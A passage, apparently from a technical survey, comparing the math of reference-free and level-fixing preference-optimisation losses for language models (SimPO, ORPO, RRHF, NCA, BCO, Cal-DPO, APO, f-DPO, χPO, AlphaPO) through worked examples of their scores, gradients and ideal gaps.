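$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Other objectives start from the average log-probability, which for a response of $n$ tokens is

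$$m(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF* (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), collect several responses to a prompt and rank them using a reward model or human labels. For each pair in which the worse response has the higher $m$, the loss adds the difference, with no target margin. The loss also includes an SFT term on the top-ranked response. Yuan and colleagues state explicitly that the trained model can also serve as a reward model, with $m$ as its score.

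SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) multiplies the same average by $\beta$ and adds a target margin $\gamma$ to the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm SimPO}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m(x,y_w)-\beta\,m(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)$$

It has no SFT term. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) came out of a problem with SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred responses only and saw the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rise as well. They therefore added a penalty to SFT, so that one stage of training would teach both the task and the preference. Let $P=e^{m}$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. ORPO's score is the log-odds of $P$, and its loss is

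$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm ORPO}=-m(x,y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w}-\log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for the larger models in the paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the second term already rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, which makes the SFT term potentially redundant if a separate SFT stage comes first.

For the worked pair, the four kinds of score are as follows:

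| Score | Objectives | Preferred (50 tokens) | Rejected (20 tokens) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | DPO, IPO, KTO | +10 | −2 | preferred |
| Summed log-probability | CPO, SLiC-HF | −60 | −22 | rejected |
| Average log-probability | SimPO, RRHF | −1.2 | −1.1 | rejected |
| Log-odds of $P$ | ORPO | −0.84 | −0.70 | rejected |

The last row follows from the one above it. The preferred response has $P=e^{-1.2}=0.30$, so its odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and the logarithm of that is −0.84.

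### Why ORPO's and SimPO's scores rank responses identically

In terms of the average log-probability, ORPO's score is $m-\log(1-e^{m})$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\Big[m-\log(1-e^{m})\Big]=\frac{1}{1-e^{m}}=\frac{1}{1-P}$$

which is always positive. The log-odds rise whenever the average rises, so for one and the same model the two scores put any set of responses in the same order. RRHF's score gives that order too, and the values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ make no difference to it once training has finished. If a model trained with ORPO ranks unseen pairs better or worse than one trained with SimPO, the cause must lie in the policies that the two losses produced.

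The gaps between scores do differ. Average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.2 are 0.1 apart in SimPO's average, but the corresponding log-odds, 2.25 and 1.51, are 0.74 apart. Around −3, the same difference in the average changes the log-odds by only about 0.105. Adding up scores or setting a cut-off for the gap could therefore give different results with the two formulas.

$P$ is not a real probability, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note of length-normalised probabilities in general. Odds of $k$ therefore do not mean that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it, which is how Hong and colleagues read them. The preferred response in the worked pair has odds of 0.43, but the model's chance of writing it is $e^{-60}$, or about one in $10^{26}$. Using odds makes a difference only because $P$ is normalised by length. Without that, $1-\pi$ would be so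 close to 1 that log-odds and log-probability would be indistinguishable.

### How their gradients differ

Zhao, Winata and colleagues make the link to SimPO more exact. When the preferred response has the higher average, ORPO's preference term is at most

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m(x,y_w)-m(x,y_l)}{1-P_l}\right)$$

and the two nearly coincide when the averages are close. This is SimPO's loss with no margin and with $1/(1-P_l)$ in the place of $\beta$. In the worked pair that factor is 1.5, and the approximation turns out to hold there too, although the ranking is wrong: it gives a gap of −0.150, against ORPO's true −0.146. ORPO thus behaves like SimPO with a $\beta$ that is at least 1 and grows as the model becomes more confident of the rejected text.

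The two methods differ in how strongly they push each token, as measured by the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's log-probability. SimPO with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ pushes each token of the preferred response up by 0.031 and each token of the rejected one down by 0.077. The push on the rejected tokens is 2.5 times as large because there are 2.5 times fewer of them. ORPO's odds term with $\lambda=0.1$ pushes preferred tokens up by 0.0015 and rejected tokens down by 0.0040, while its SFT term pushes each preferred token up by 0.02, about thirteen times as much as the odds term does. At this setting ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a small penalty on the rejected response, which is also how Hong and colleagues present it.

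Hong and colleagues chose the odds over the plain ratio $P_w/P_l$ because they expected the ratio to suppress rejected text too strongly. Suppose the rejected response has $P=0.3$ and the target score gap is 2. With log-odds, raising the preferred response to $P=0.76$ is enough. With the log-ratio, the preferred response would need an impossible $P$ of 2.2, so training has to lower the rejected response to 0.135 or less. The argument is sound for a fixed scale, but they compared the odds only with log-ratios multiplied by 0.2 or 1. With SimPO's $\beta$ of 2, an average log-probability gap of 1 gives a score gap of 2, so raising the preferred response to $P=0.82$ is enough.

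The ORPO paper states that the factor $1/(1-P)$ amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the factor grows as $P$ rises, from 1.4 at $P=0.3$ to 10 at $P=0.9$. When a model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its logit (the raw network output before conversion to probabilities) is $1-p$, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in SimPO training, where a small share of tokens, mostly those with low probability, had by far the largest gradients. In ORPO, $1/(1-P)$ counteracts this shrinkage, and it cancels $1-p$ exactly if every token in the response has the same probability.

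RRHF's hinge loss gives the same gradient weight to every wrongly ordered pair, however small the error, and none to correctly ordered pairs. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) argues that this constant weight may be too large, since it keeps lowering the worse response's probability at full strength until the order flips. Yuan and colleagues had themselves found that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 made the model worse.

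### What the reference used to remove

A summed log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)$$

A response's log-likelihood is the sum of DPO's log-ratio, which is the change made by preference training, and the reference model's log-likelihood, which is the value before that training. In the worked pair, the log-ratio favours the preferred response by 12, but the reference log-likelihood favours the rejected one by 50, so the total is −38. Averaging over tokens shrinks the reference part but doesn't remove it. The preferred response gained 0.2 per token and the rejected one lost 0.1, a difference of 0.3. The reference model's averages were −1.4 and −1.0, a difference of −0.4, so the total is still −0.1.

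Common wording therefore scores high regardless of its quality. Suppose a model adds a ten-token stock closing to the 20-token answer, and each added token is highly predictable, with a log-probability of −0.05. The summed log-probability falls only slightly, from −22 to −22.5, but the average rises from −1.1 to −0.75, a bigger gain than most real improvements in content would produce. If the reference model assigns the added tokens the same log-probabilities, the log-ratio does not change.

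Yuan and colleagues tested how well a model's average log-probability predicts human preferences before and after RRHF training. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, an untuned LLaMA model and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version, both gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability in 45.1% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. RRHF training raised the figure to 61.8%, which made the score a usable predictor of preferences, though the explicit reward model that had ranked the training responses reached 68.5%.

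The prior may be useful if the model has already been through preference training. Its probabilities may then reflect what it learned there, which a log-ratio measured from that point leaves out. This could matter for the many experiments that start from a company's finished chat model, whose training history is partly unknown. But when Yuan and colleagues scored pairs with an Alpaca model they had trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, its average log-probability ranked only 46.0% of them correctly. The training had improved the model's answers without improving how well its likelihood ranked answers.

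Another reason to drop the reference model, according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), is that the log-ratio is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. The first case doesn't arise, because a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero. The second is more plausible, since a response unlike anything the reference model would write gets a score that is the difference between two large, unreliable numbers.

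The two kinds of training also weight pairs differently at the start. At the first step of DPO the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair gets the same weight, one half. With a reference-free loss, the initial weights depend on how likely the SFT model already makes each response. Before training, the worked pair has average log-probabilities of −1.4 for the preferred response and −1.0 for the rejected one. SimPO (again with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$) gives this pair a weight of 0.86, and CPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives it 0.99. These losses thus concentrate on pairs where the preferred response was initially less likely. The higher held-out accuracy that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO suggests that correcting these rankings can carry over to unseen responses.

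### Is SimPO just DPO with a uniform reference?

Xu and colleagues justify CPO by replacing DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution. If $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives every response the same probability, the two reference terms in the DPO loss cancel, leaving CPO's preference term. Gorbatovski and colleagues mention in passing that one can treat SimPO the same way.

The algebra for CPO is correct. Xu and colleagues also offer a supporting theorem, which states that if the reference is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, the loss with a uniform reference is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. This doesn't imply that the two losses have the same minimum, because some bound of this kind always exists. The function $-\log\sigma$ never changes faster than its argument, so replacing one reference with another changes a pair's loss by at most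 $\beta$ times the difference between the two references' log-probability gaps.

A uniform reference also changes the problem that the policy is supposed to solve. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

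where $H$ is the entropy. Nothing in this objective favours fluent text except the reward itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random string of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −1,151, while a fluent response of that length might have −100. With $\beta=0.1$, the fluent response's implicit reward is then 105 higher than the random string's would be under the uniform model. Preference pairs almost never compare fluent text with random tokens, so this enormous part of the reward comes from pretraining and not from anyone's preferences.

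In practice, models trained with SimPO stay fluent. Meng and colleagues attribute this to small learning rates, a preference dataset that covers many tasks, and language models' robustness when learning from new data. They found that SimPO's policies stayed reasonably close in KL divergence to the SFT model, where training starts, even though the loss contains no reference model or KL term. They warn, however, that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

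SimPO's division by length complicates the argument, because a reference can be uniform in two ways. It can give equal probability to every response up to some maximum length, or to every token in a vocabulary of size $V$, so that a response of $n$ tokens has probability $V^{-n}$. With a summed log-ratio, only the first kind cancels. The second adds $\log V$ per token, about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000, and changes the worked pair's scores to +516 and +208, which favours the preferred response merely because it is longer. With an averaged log-ratio, the reference that is uniform over tokens adds 11.5 to both averages and cancels, while the one that is uniform over responses leaves a term that depends on length. SimPO is therefore length-normalised DPO with a reference that is uniform over tokens, plus a target margin.

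But length-normalised DPO is not the DPO that follows from RLHF. Suppose a policy is optimal for the KL-regularised objective with reward $r$. Dividing its log-ratio by length gives

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)}{n}$$

The two responses in a pair usually have different lengths, so $Z(x)$ no longer cancels once each score is divided by length. Even where $\beta\log Z(x)=0$, this division can reverse the order of the two responses, as it can in the token-averaged version of IPO. The averaged score can therefore misrank a pair even if the policy is exactly the one RLHF aims for, whether or not the reference is uniform.

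SimPO's score can be read as a true reward. Yoon and colleagues write it as $\beta m(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, apparently by analogy with DPO. A suitable constant exists, though it is not DPO's $Z$. From any reward function $r$, we can subtract a number $c(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. The sum of $e^{\,n(r-c)/\beta}$ over all responses up to the maximum length, where $n$ is the length of each response, falls steadily as $c$ grows, so exactly one value of $c$ makes it equal 1. With that value, the terms form a probability distribution whose average log-probabilities, times $\beta$, equal the shifted rewards. SimPO can therefore represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences, as DPO can, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy representing them is the one RLHF would produce.

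### The target margin and the ideal gap

Suppose again that a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and let $h$ be its SimPO score minus the second's, with $\beta$ included. The expected loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(h-\gamma)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h-\gamma)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$p\,\sigma(\gamma-h)=(1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+h)$$

and solving for $h$ gives

$$e^{h}=\frac{(2p-1)e^{\gamma}+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2e^{2\gamma}+4p(1-p)}}{2(1-p)}$$

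With $\gamma=0$ this reduces to the odds $p/(1-p)$, as in DPO, and at $p=0.8$ the gap is 1.39. With $\gamma=1$ the gap is 2.15. The margin widens every gap without changing which response scores higher. Reading the wider gap as a Bradley-Terry score overestimates the majority, because $\sigma(2.15)$ is 90%, not 80%.

The other losses have ideal gaps too, if one ignores their SFT terms and expresses each gap in the units that the loss uses:

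| Share preferring the first response | CPO, ORPO | SimPO, $\gamma=1$ | SLiC-HF, $\delta=1$ | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 1 or more | 0 or more |

The logistic losses estimate the strength of a preference and, like DPO, have no finite optimum when every label agrees. The ideal gap for SLiC-HF's hinge loss is always at its margin, so it indicates only which response the majority prefers. RRHF's ideal gap is zero if even one rater disagrees with the others. This did no harm in RRHF's main experiments, because a reward model ranked the responses consistently, but it makes the loss a poor fit for raw human votes.

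When the preferred response leads by exactly $\gamma$, SimPO's gradient still has half its maximum weight, so the margin is not a ceiling like IPO's $1/(2\tau)$. With $\beta=2$, a score gap of 2.15 means that the average log-probabilities per token differ by 1.08. For two responses of 200 tokens, the total log-probabilities then differ by about 215, whereas DPO with $\beta=0.1$ requires a log-ratio gap of 13.9 at the same $p$.

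Meng and colleagues take SimPO's margin $\gamma$ from an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for sport, where it represents home advantage. In sport, the home team is known before the match. In SimPO, the margin always counts against the winning response, which is known only after the rater has chosen, so the probabilities of the two outcomes do not add up to one. With equal scores and $\gamma=1$, each response would win 27% of the time, leaving 46% unaccounted for. This makes the margin hard to defend as a description of how people choose, though it still makes sense as a training device.

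Zhao, Winata and colleagues doubt the home-advantage reading for a different reason. When they added a margin to DPO, results on AlpacaEval 2 got steadily worse as the margin grew. They propose that SimPO's margin stands in for a reference model, a hypothetical policy that already favours every preferred response by a fixed factor per token. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ the factor is $e^{\gamma/\beta}$, or 1.65, so on this view the reference is not uniform. The algebra works for a dataset in which each pair appears once. If raters disagree and the same pair appears in both orders, no such policy can exist, since it would have to favour each response over the other. The reading also cannot be used to rank a new pair, because the hypothetical reference depends on a preference label that the user does not have.

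A mixed objective subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the reference model's average log-probability, so $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalised DPO. In the reported tests, a value in between worked better than either end. For the pair in the worked example, the score gap is $-0.1+0.4\alpha$, so the preferred response ranks first when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25.

### Should a reward match the likelihood used in generation?

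Meng and colleagues defend SimPO's score mainly by arguing that a reward should agree with the quantity that guides generation. DPO's score depends on a reference model that isn't used during generation, which is why it could disagree so often with the policy's own probabilities in their experiment. SimPO removes this mismatch by training the average log-probability directly. They add that developers already use this average to rank candidates in beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most promising, and to pick answers in multiple-choice tests.

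Outside those uses, SimPO's score matches generation only loosely. Sampling at temperature 1 produces each response with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, whose logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities, not their average. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step and never compares complete responses. If agreement with generation mattered most, the summed score of CPO and SLiC-HF should do better than SimPO's average under ordinary sampling.

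When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO and trained Mistral-7B, the model's length-controlled win rate (which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers) on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. They think this happens because a longer preferred response starts with a much lower summed score, as in the worked pair at −60 against −22, so training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to make up the difference. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues had seen a similar problem with SLiC-HF. When they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected that this was because the summaries came from other models, since training on the model's own samples converged. They used their ranking model to choose a checkpoint,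 whose summaries averaged 41 words, against 24 for the SFT model.

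## Objectives that fix the level of the score or change its shape

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not fix their absolute level. NCA, BCO, Cal-DPO, APO-zero and ASFT add terms that act on each response separately and pull its score towards a level. f-DPO, χPO and AlphaPO keep the pairwise loss but replace the logarithm in the score with another function.

### Why a pairwise loss leaves the level free

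Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the gap between them, so the loss stays the same. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe this in terms of gradients: the gradients of a pairwise loss with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero over a prompt's scores. The gradients of a pointwise loss generally don't sum to zero.

In theory, normalisation fixes the level of the score. The policy's probabilities sum to one, so the average of $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the log-ratio, must be 1 over responses drawn from the reference model. If training determined the gaps between all possible responses, this condition would determine every score. But the data usually contain only two responses per prompt, and both can lose probability to responses outside the pair. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback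 with DPO and found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept growing while the preferred responses' log-ratios fell below zero. They suspect that this is why DPO can harm mathematical reasoning, where the preferred response is often the correct solution.

### Five losses and their ideal scores

Let $u=\beta s$ be the scaled log-ratio and $P$ the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The last column gives the ideal scores of two responses, assuming that 80% of people prefer the first, that $\beta=0.1$, and that each score can vary freely.

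| Objective | Loss for one pair | Ideal scores |
|---|---|---|
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(u_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_l)$ | $u$ = 0.47 and −0.92 |
| BCO | $-\log\sigma(u_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-u_l)$ | $u$ = δ + 1.39 and δ − 1.39 |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)+\big(s_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(s_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $u$ = 0.29 and −0.29 |
| APO-zero | $-\sigma(u_w)+\sigma(u_l)$ | $u$ = +∞ and −∞ |
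| ASFT | $-(1+\lambda)\log P_w-\lambda\log(1-P_l)$ | log-odds of $P$ = 1.39 and −1.39, ignoring the SFT term |

NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They imagine drawing a response from either the ideal policy or the reference model, with equal chances, and train $\sigma(u)$ to estimate the probability that it came from the ideal policy. The two terms weighted by one half stand for draws from the reference model. One of them acts on the preferred response too and, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, counterbalances the growth of its score. If a share $p$ of people prefer a response to its alternative, its expected loss is

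$$-p\log\sigma(u)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u)$$

with its minimum at $e^{u}=2p$. The gap between the two responses is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same as DPO's. When everyone prefers the first response, its $u$ stops at $\log 2$, or 0.69, and only the other response's score falls without limit.

BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) trains a classifier to predict a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from $u$. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that its loss on a pair always exceeds DPO's. With $a=u_w-\delta$ and $b=\delta-u_l$, the proof needs only

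$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})>1+e^{-(a+b)}$$

They conclude that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss. But the classifier's loss is only an upper bound on DPO's, and the two can have different minima. When 80% of people prefer the first response, BCO's ideal gap is 2.77, twice DPO's 1.39. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the loss of ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) is likewise an upper bound on ORPO's.

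The shift $\delta$ is halfway between the average score of the thumbs-up examples and that of the thumbs-down examples. Adding a constant to every score in the dataset raises $\delta$ by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged, so BCO fixes a response's level relative to the rest of the data but not its absolute level. Without the shift, the classifier would be centred on zero, and if all scores drifted to around −5, thumbs-down examples would get less than 1% of the maximum gradient. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits BCO with keeping gradients informative across examples. When Jung and colleagues tested two models on two datasets, BCO beat the classifier without the shift in all four cases and DPO in two of them.

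Cal-DPO pulls the log-ratios towards $\pm1/(2\beta)$, which is ±5 in the table's example. With 80% agreement, the two squared terms alone would put the log-ratios at ±3, and the logistic term brings them to ±2.9. Cal-DPO is therefore close to IPO with a fixed level and about twice the gap.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced APO-zero in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, as one of a family of objectives called Anchored Preference Optimization. APO-zero's expected loss for a response is $(1-2p)\,\sigma(u)$, so the ideal score is $+\infty$ when $p > 1/2$ and $-\infty$ when $p < 1/2$. As with KTO, actual training stops while the score is still finite.

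### Which levels can be read as quantities

When the data are thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses, BCO is the objective most likely to produce a calibrated score. Without further weighting, the difference between two ideal scores equals the difference in the log-odds of a thumbs-up, even for answers to different prompts. This holds only if users apply the same standard to every prompt and the network can fit the labels.

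The full BCO loss deliberately gives up this property. A model that writes well and codes badly collects thumbs-up mostly on writing prompts and thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts. To correct for this imbalance, Jung and colleagues weight each thumbs-down example by the odds that its prompt comes from the thumbs-up data. The ideal score then becomes, up to a constant, the response's log-odds of approval minus the log-odds of approval for all responses to that prompt. Suppose 30% of users approve of a coding answer, where the average for coding is 20%, and 70% approve of a piece of writing, where the average for writing is 80%. The coding answer scores +0.54 and the writing scores −0.54, although far more users approve of the writing.

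Normalisation limits how high log-ratios can go under any loss. If the reference model writes good answers to a prompt 90% of the time, training can multiply their total probability by at most 1.11, so their average log-ratio (weighted by the reference probabilities) cannot exceed 0.11. If it writes good answers 1% of the time, their average log-ratio can reach 4.6. The log-ratio can therefore match absolute approval for a few sampled responses but not for everything the model might write.

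NCA's level has an exact meaning only for $\beta=1$. The derivation requires $e^{\beta s}$ to average 1 over the reference model's responses, while normalisation requires $e^{s}$ to average 1 over them. With $\beta$ below 1, both can hold only if the policy equals the reference model. Chen, He and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$ in their main experiments. The reading $e^{u}=2p$ can still hold for the responses in the data if the probabilities of other responses adjust to keep the policy normalised.

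*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* describes NCA as optimising absolute rather than relative values, but "absolute" here refers to likelihood, not quality. NCA can also train on numerical ratings, which it converts into weights proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. Ratings of 9 and 7 give the same weights as ratings of 4 and 2, so a prompt with two excellent answers can get the same target scores as a prompt with two poor ones.

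Xiao, Yuan and colleagues call a score calibrated when the log-ratio $s$ equals $r/\beta$. The exact relation is $s=r/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so their definition can hold for every response only if the rewards make $Z(x)=1$. They don't have true rewards, so they use ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one. These values only restate the preference label. If half of the reference model's responses had reward ½ and half had −½, $Z(x)$ would be about 74 at $\beta=0.1$.

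The targets can also be unreachable. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback, Cal-DPO worked best with $\beta$ between 0.0003 and 0.0005, which puts the targets at ±1,000 or beyond. The log-probability of a 200-token response that averages −1 per token can rise by at most 200. At these settings, the squared terms act as a strong, nearly constant push and do not estimate anything.

Even so, an objective that keeps the preferred response probable may be useful. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues' SFT model scored 28.1%. DPO lowered this to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. However, a pairwise hinge loss that doesn't fix the level of the score reached 33.7%, so fixing the level is not the only way to avoid the drop in accuracy.

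*ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the identity $\sigma(\log\frac{P}{1-P})=P$. Ignoring the SFT term, the ideal $P$ equals the share of people who prefer the response, here 0.8 and 0.2. The paper writes the loss with the probability of the whole response, but Gorbatovski and colleagues list ASFT among the length-normalised methods, and, as with ORPO, the odds make little sense without normalisation. The push on a rejected response with a total log-probability of −22 would then be about $3\times10^{-10}\lambda$, leaving only supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. With normalisation, a score of zero means a typical token probability of one half. Whether a response scores above zero depends on how predictable its text is as well as on how much people like it.

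Under APO-zero, a score of zero means that the response is exactly as likely as before training. Using this loss assumes that preferred responses should end up above zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that whether they should depends on the model, since a strong model gets worse if it imitates the better of two weak answers. For such data they propose APO-down, with the loss $\sigma(u_w)-\sigma(u_w-u_l)$, which lowers both scores, the rejected one more than the preferred one.

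Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with APO-zero and with APO-down, and the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, was averaged over 18 checkpoints. When GPT-4 Turbo had written the preferred responses by revising the model's own answers, the score rose 2.9 points with APO-zero and fell 5.2 with APO-down. With older UltraFeedback responses, where weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred responses, it rose 0.6 with APO-down and fell 2.0 with APO-zero. The two losses ranked the same way on a second version of the benchmark. The right level for a preferred response thus depends on what the model could already write, which the preference label does not record.

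### From a divergence to a score

DPO's logarithm comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replace that penalty with a general $f$-divergence and call the resulting method f-DPO. Let $\rho=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)$ be the probability ratio, whose logarithm is $s$. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the objective is

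$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[f(\rho)\big]$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(\rho)+\lambda(x)$$

The multiplier is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. The implicit reward is $\beta f'(\rho)$. If $f(\rho)=\rho\log\rho$, the penalty is the usual KL divergence (called reverse KL in this context) and $f'(\rho)=\log\rho+1$, which gives DPO.

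The derivation fails if the best policy gives some response zero probability, because the constraint $\pi\ge0$ then adds a term that differs between responses. Wang, Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that $f'$ be invertible and undefined at zero. For the divergences they use, $f'$ falls to minus infinity there, so no finite reward can make a probability zero. The χ² divergence doesn't meet this requirement, because its $f'(\rho)=2(\rho-1)$ is −2 at zero. Under it, the best policy gives zero probability to any response with a low enough reward.

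χPO repairs this by combining the two penalties. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, present it as a one-line change to DPO. With $f(\rho)=\tfrac12(\rho-1)^2+\rho\log\rho$, the derivative is

$$f'(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

The shape of the score determines how far training has to move probabilities. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and $\beta=0.1$, so that $f'$ must differ by 13.9 between the two responses. The table shows the change needed if only one response's probability moves from its reference value:

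| Penalty | $f'(\rho)$, up to a constant | Preferred response moves | Rejected response moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log\rho$ | up 1,000,000-fold | down 1,000,000-fold |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$ | impossible | down 2,100,000-fold |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | $2(1-\rho^{-1/2})$ | impossible | down 63-fold |
| Forward KL | $-1/\rho$ | impossible | down 15-fold |
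| χ² plus reverse KL (χPO) | $\rho+\log\rho$ | up 12-fold | down 390,000-fold |

Forward KL penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference model would write, so a modest fall in a response's probability is enough to express a clear preference against it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues wanted this effect to keep the model's output varied.

χPO mainly restrains increases. Its purpose is to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy puts too much probability on responses that look good only because the data about them are thin. Huang and colleagues show that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Under KL, going from 100 to 1,000 times the reference probability costs only 2.3β in reward, while under χPO it costs about 900β. They prove that χPO needs data that cover the responses of one good policy, rather than those of every policy it might learn.

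AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's score. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, add a parameter $\alpha$, and the score becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(1-P^{-\alpha}\big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the score becomes $\beta\log P$, which is SimPO's score. A positive $\alpha$ stretches the differences between scores, strongly for improbable responses and only slightly for highly probable ones. "AlphaPO: Reward Shape Matters for LLM Alignment" reports relative improvements of 7% to 10% over SimPO on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which would raise a benchmark result of 40 to about 43 or 44.

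### When a new formula can change the ranking

For a fixed model and prompt, replacing a score with a strictly increasing function of it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The scores of DPO, IPO, KTO, NCA, BCO, Cal-DPO, APO-zero, f-DPO and χPO are all strictly increasing functions of the whole-response ratio $\rho$, so they give the same ranking. ASFT and AlphaPO rank responses by $P$, as do SimPO, RRHF and ORPO. Constants such as $\delta$ and $z_0$ don't change the ranking.

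In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' experiments on Anthropic's dialogues, a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached an "alignment accuracy" (their term) of 67.2% with reverse KL, 66.8% with Jensen-Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. The three formulas would rank responses identically on any one model, so the 13-point drop with forward KL must come from differences between the trained policies.

Rounding is a minor exception. The Jensen-Shannon score levels off at $\log 2$, so log-ratios of 20 and 30 give scores that differ by about two billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to the same value.

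The order can change when a formula uses information that the old score lacks. Dividing by length does this, as does removing or replacing the reference model. For example, on 100 held-out pairs of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revised answers and the originals, the preferred revisions had higher log-ratios on average after training, but the rejected originals remained more probable because the model had written them itself. Applying a curve to each token's ratio and summing the results can also change the order. Suppose one response has token ratios of 4 and 0.25, and another has 1.2 and 1. The products are 1 and 1.2, so every whole-response formula ranks the second higher. Summing $\rho+\log\rho$ over tokens gives 4.25 and 2.38, which ranks the first higher.

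Two formulas can rank responses in the same order but differ in which of two gaps is larger. Suppose one pair of responses has ratios of 100 and 10, and another has ratios of 1 and 0.05. The logarithm gives the first pair a gap of 2.3 and the second a larger gap of 3.0, while χPO's formula gives the first a gap of 92 and the second a gap of 4.

### What general frameworks settle

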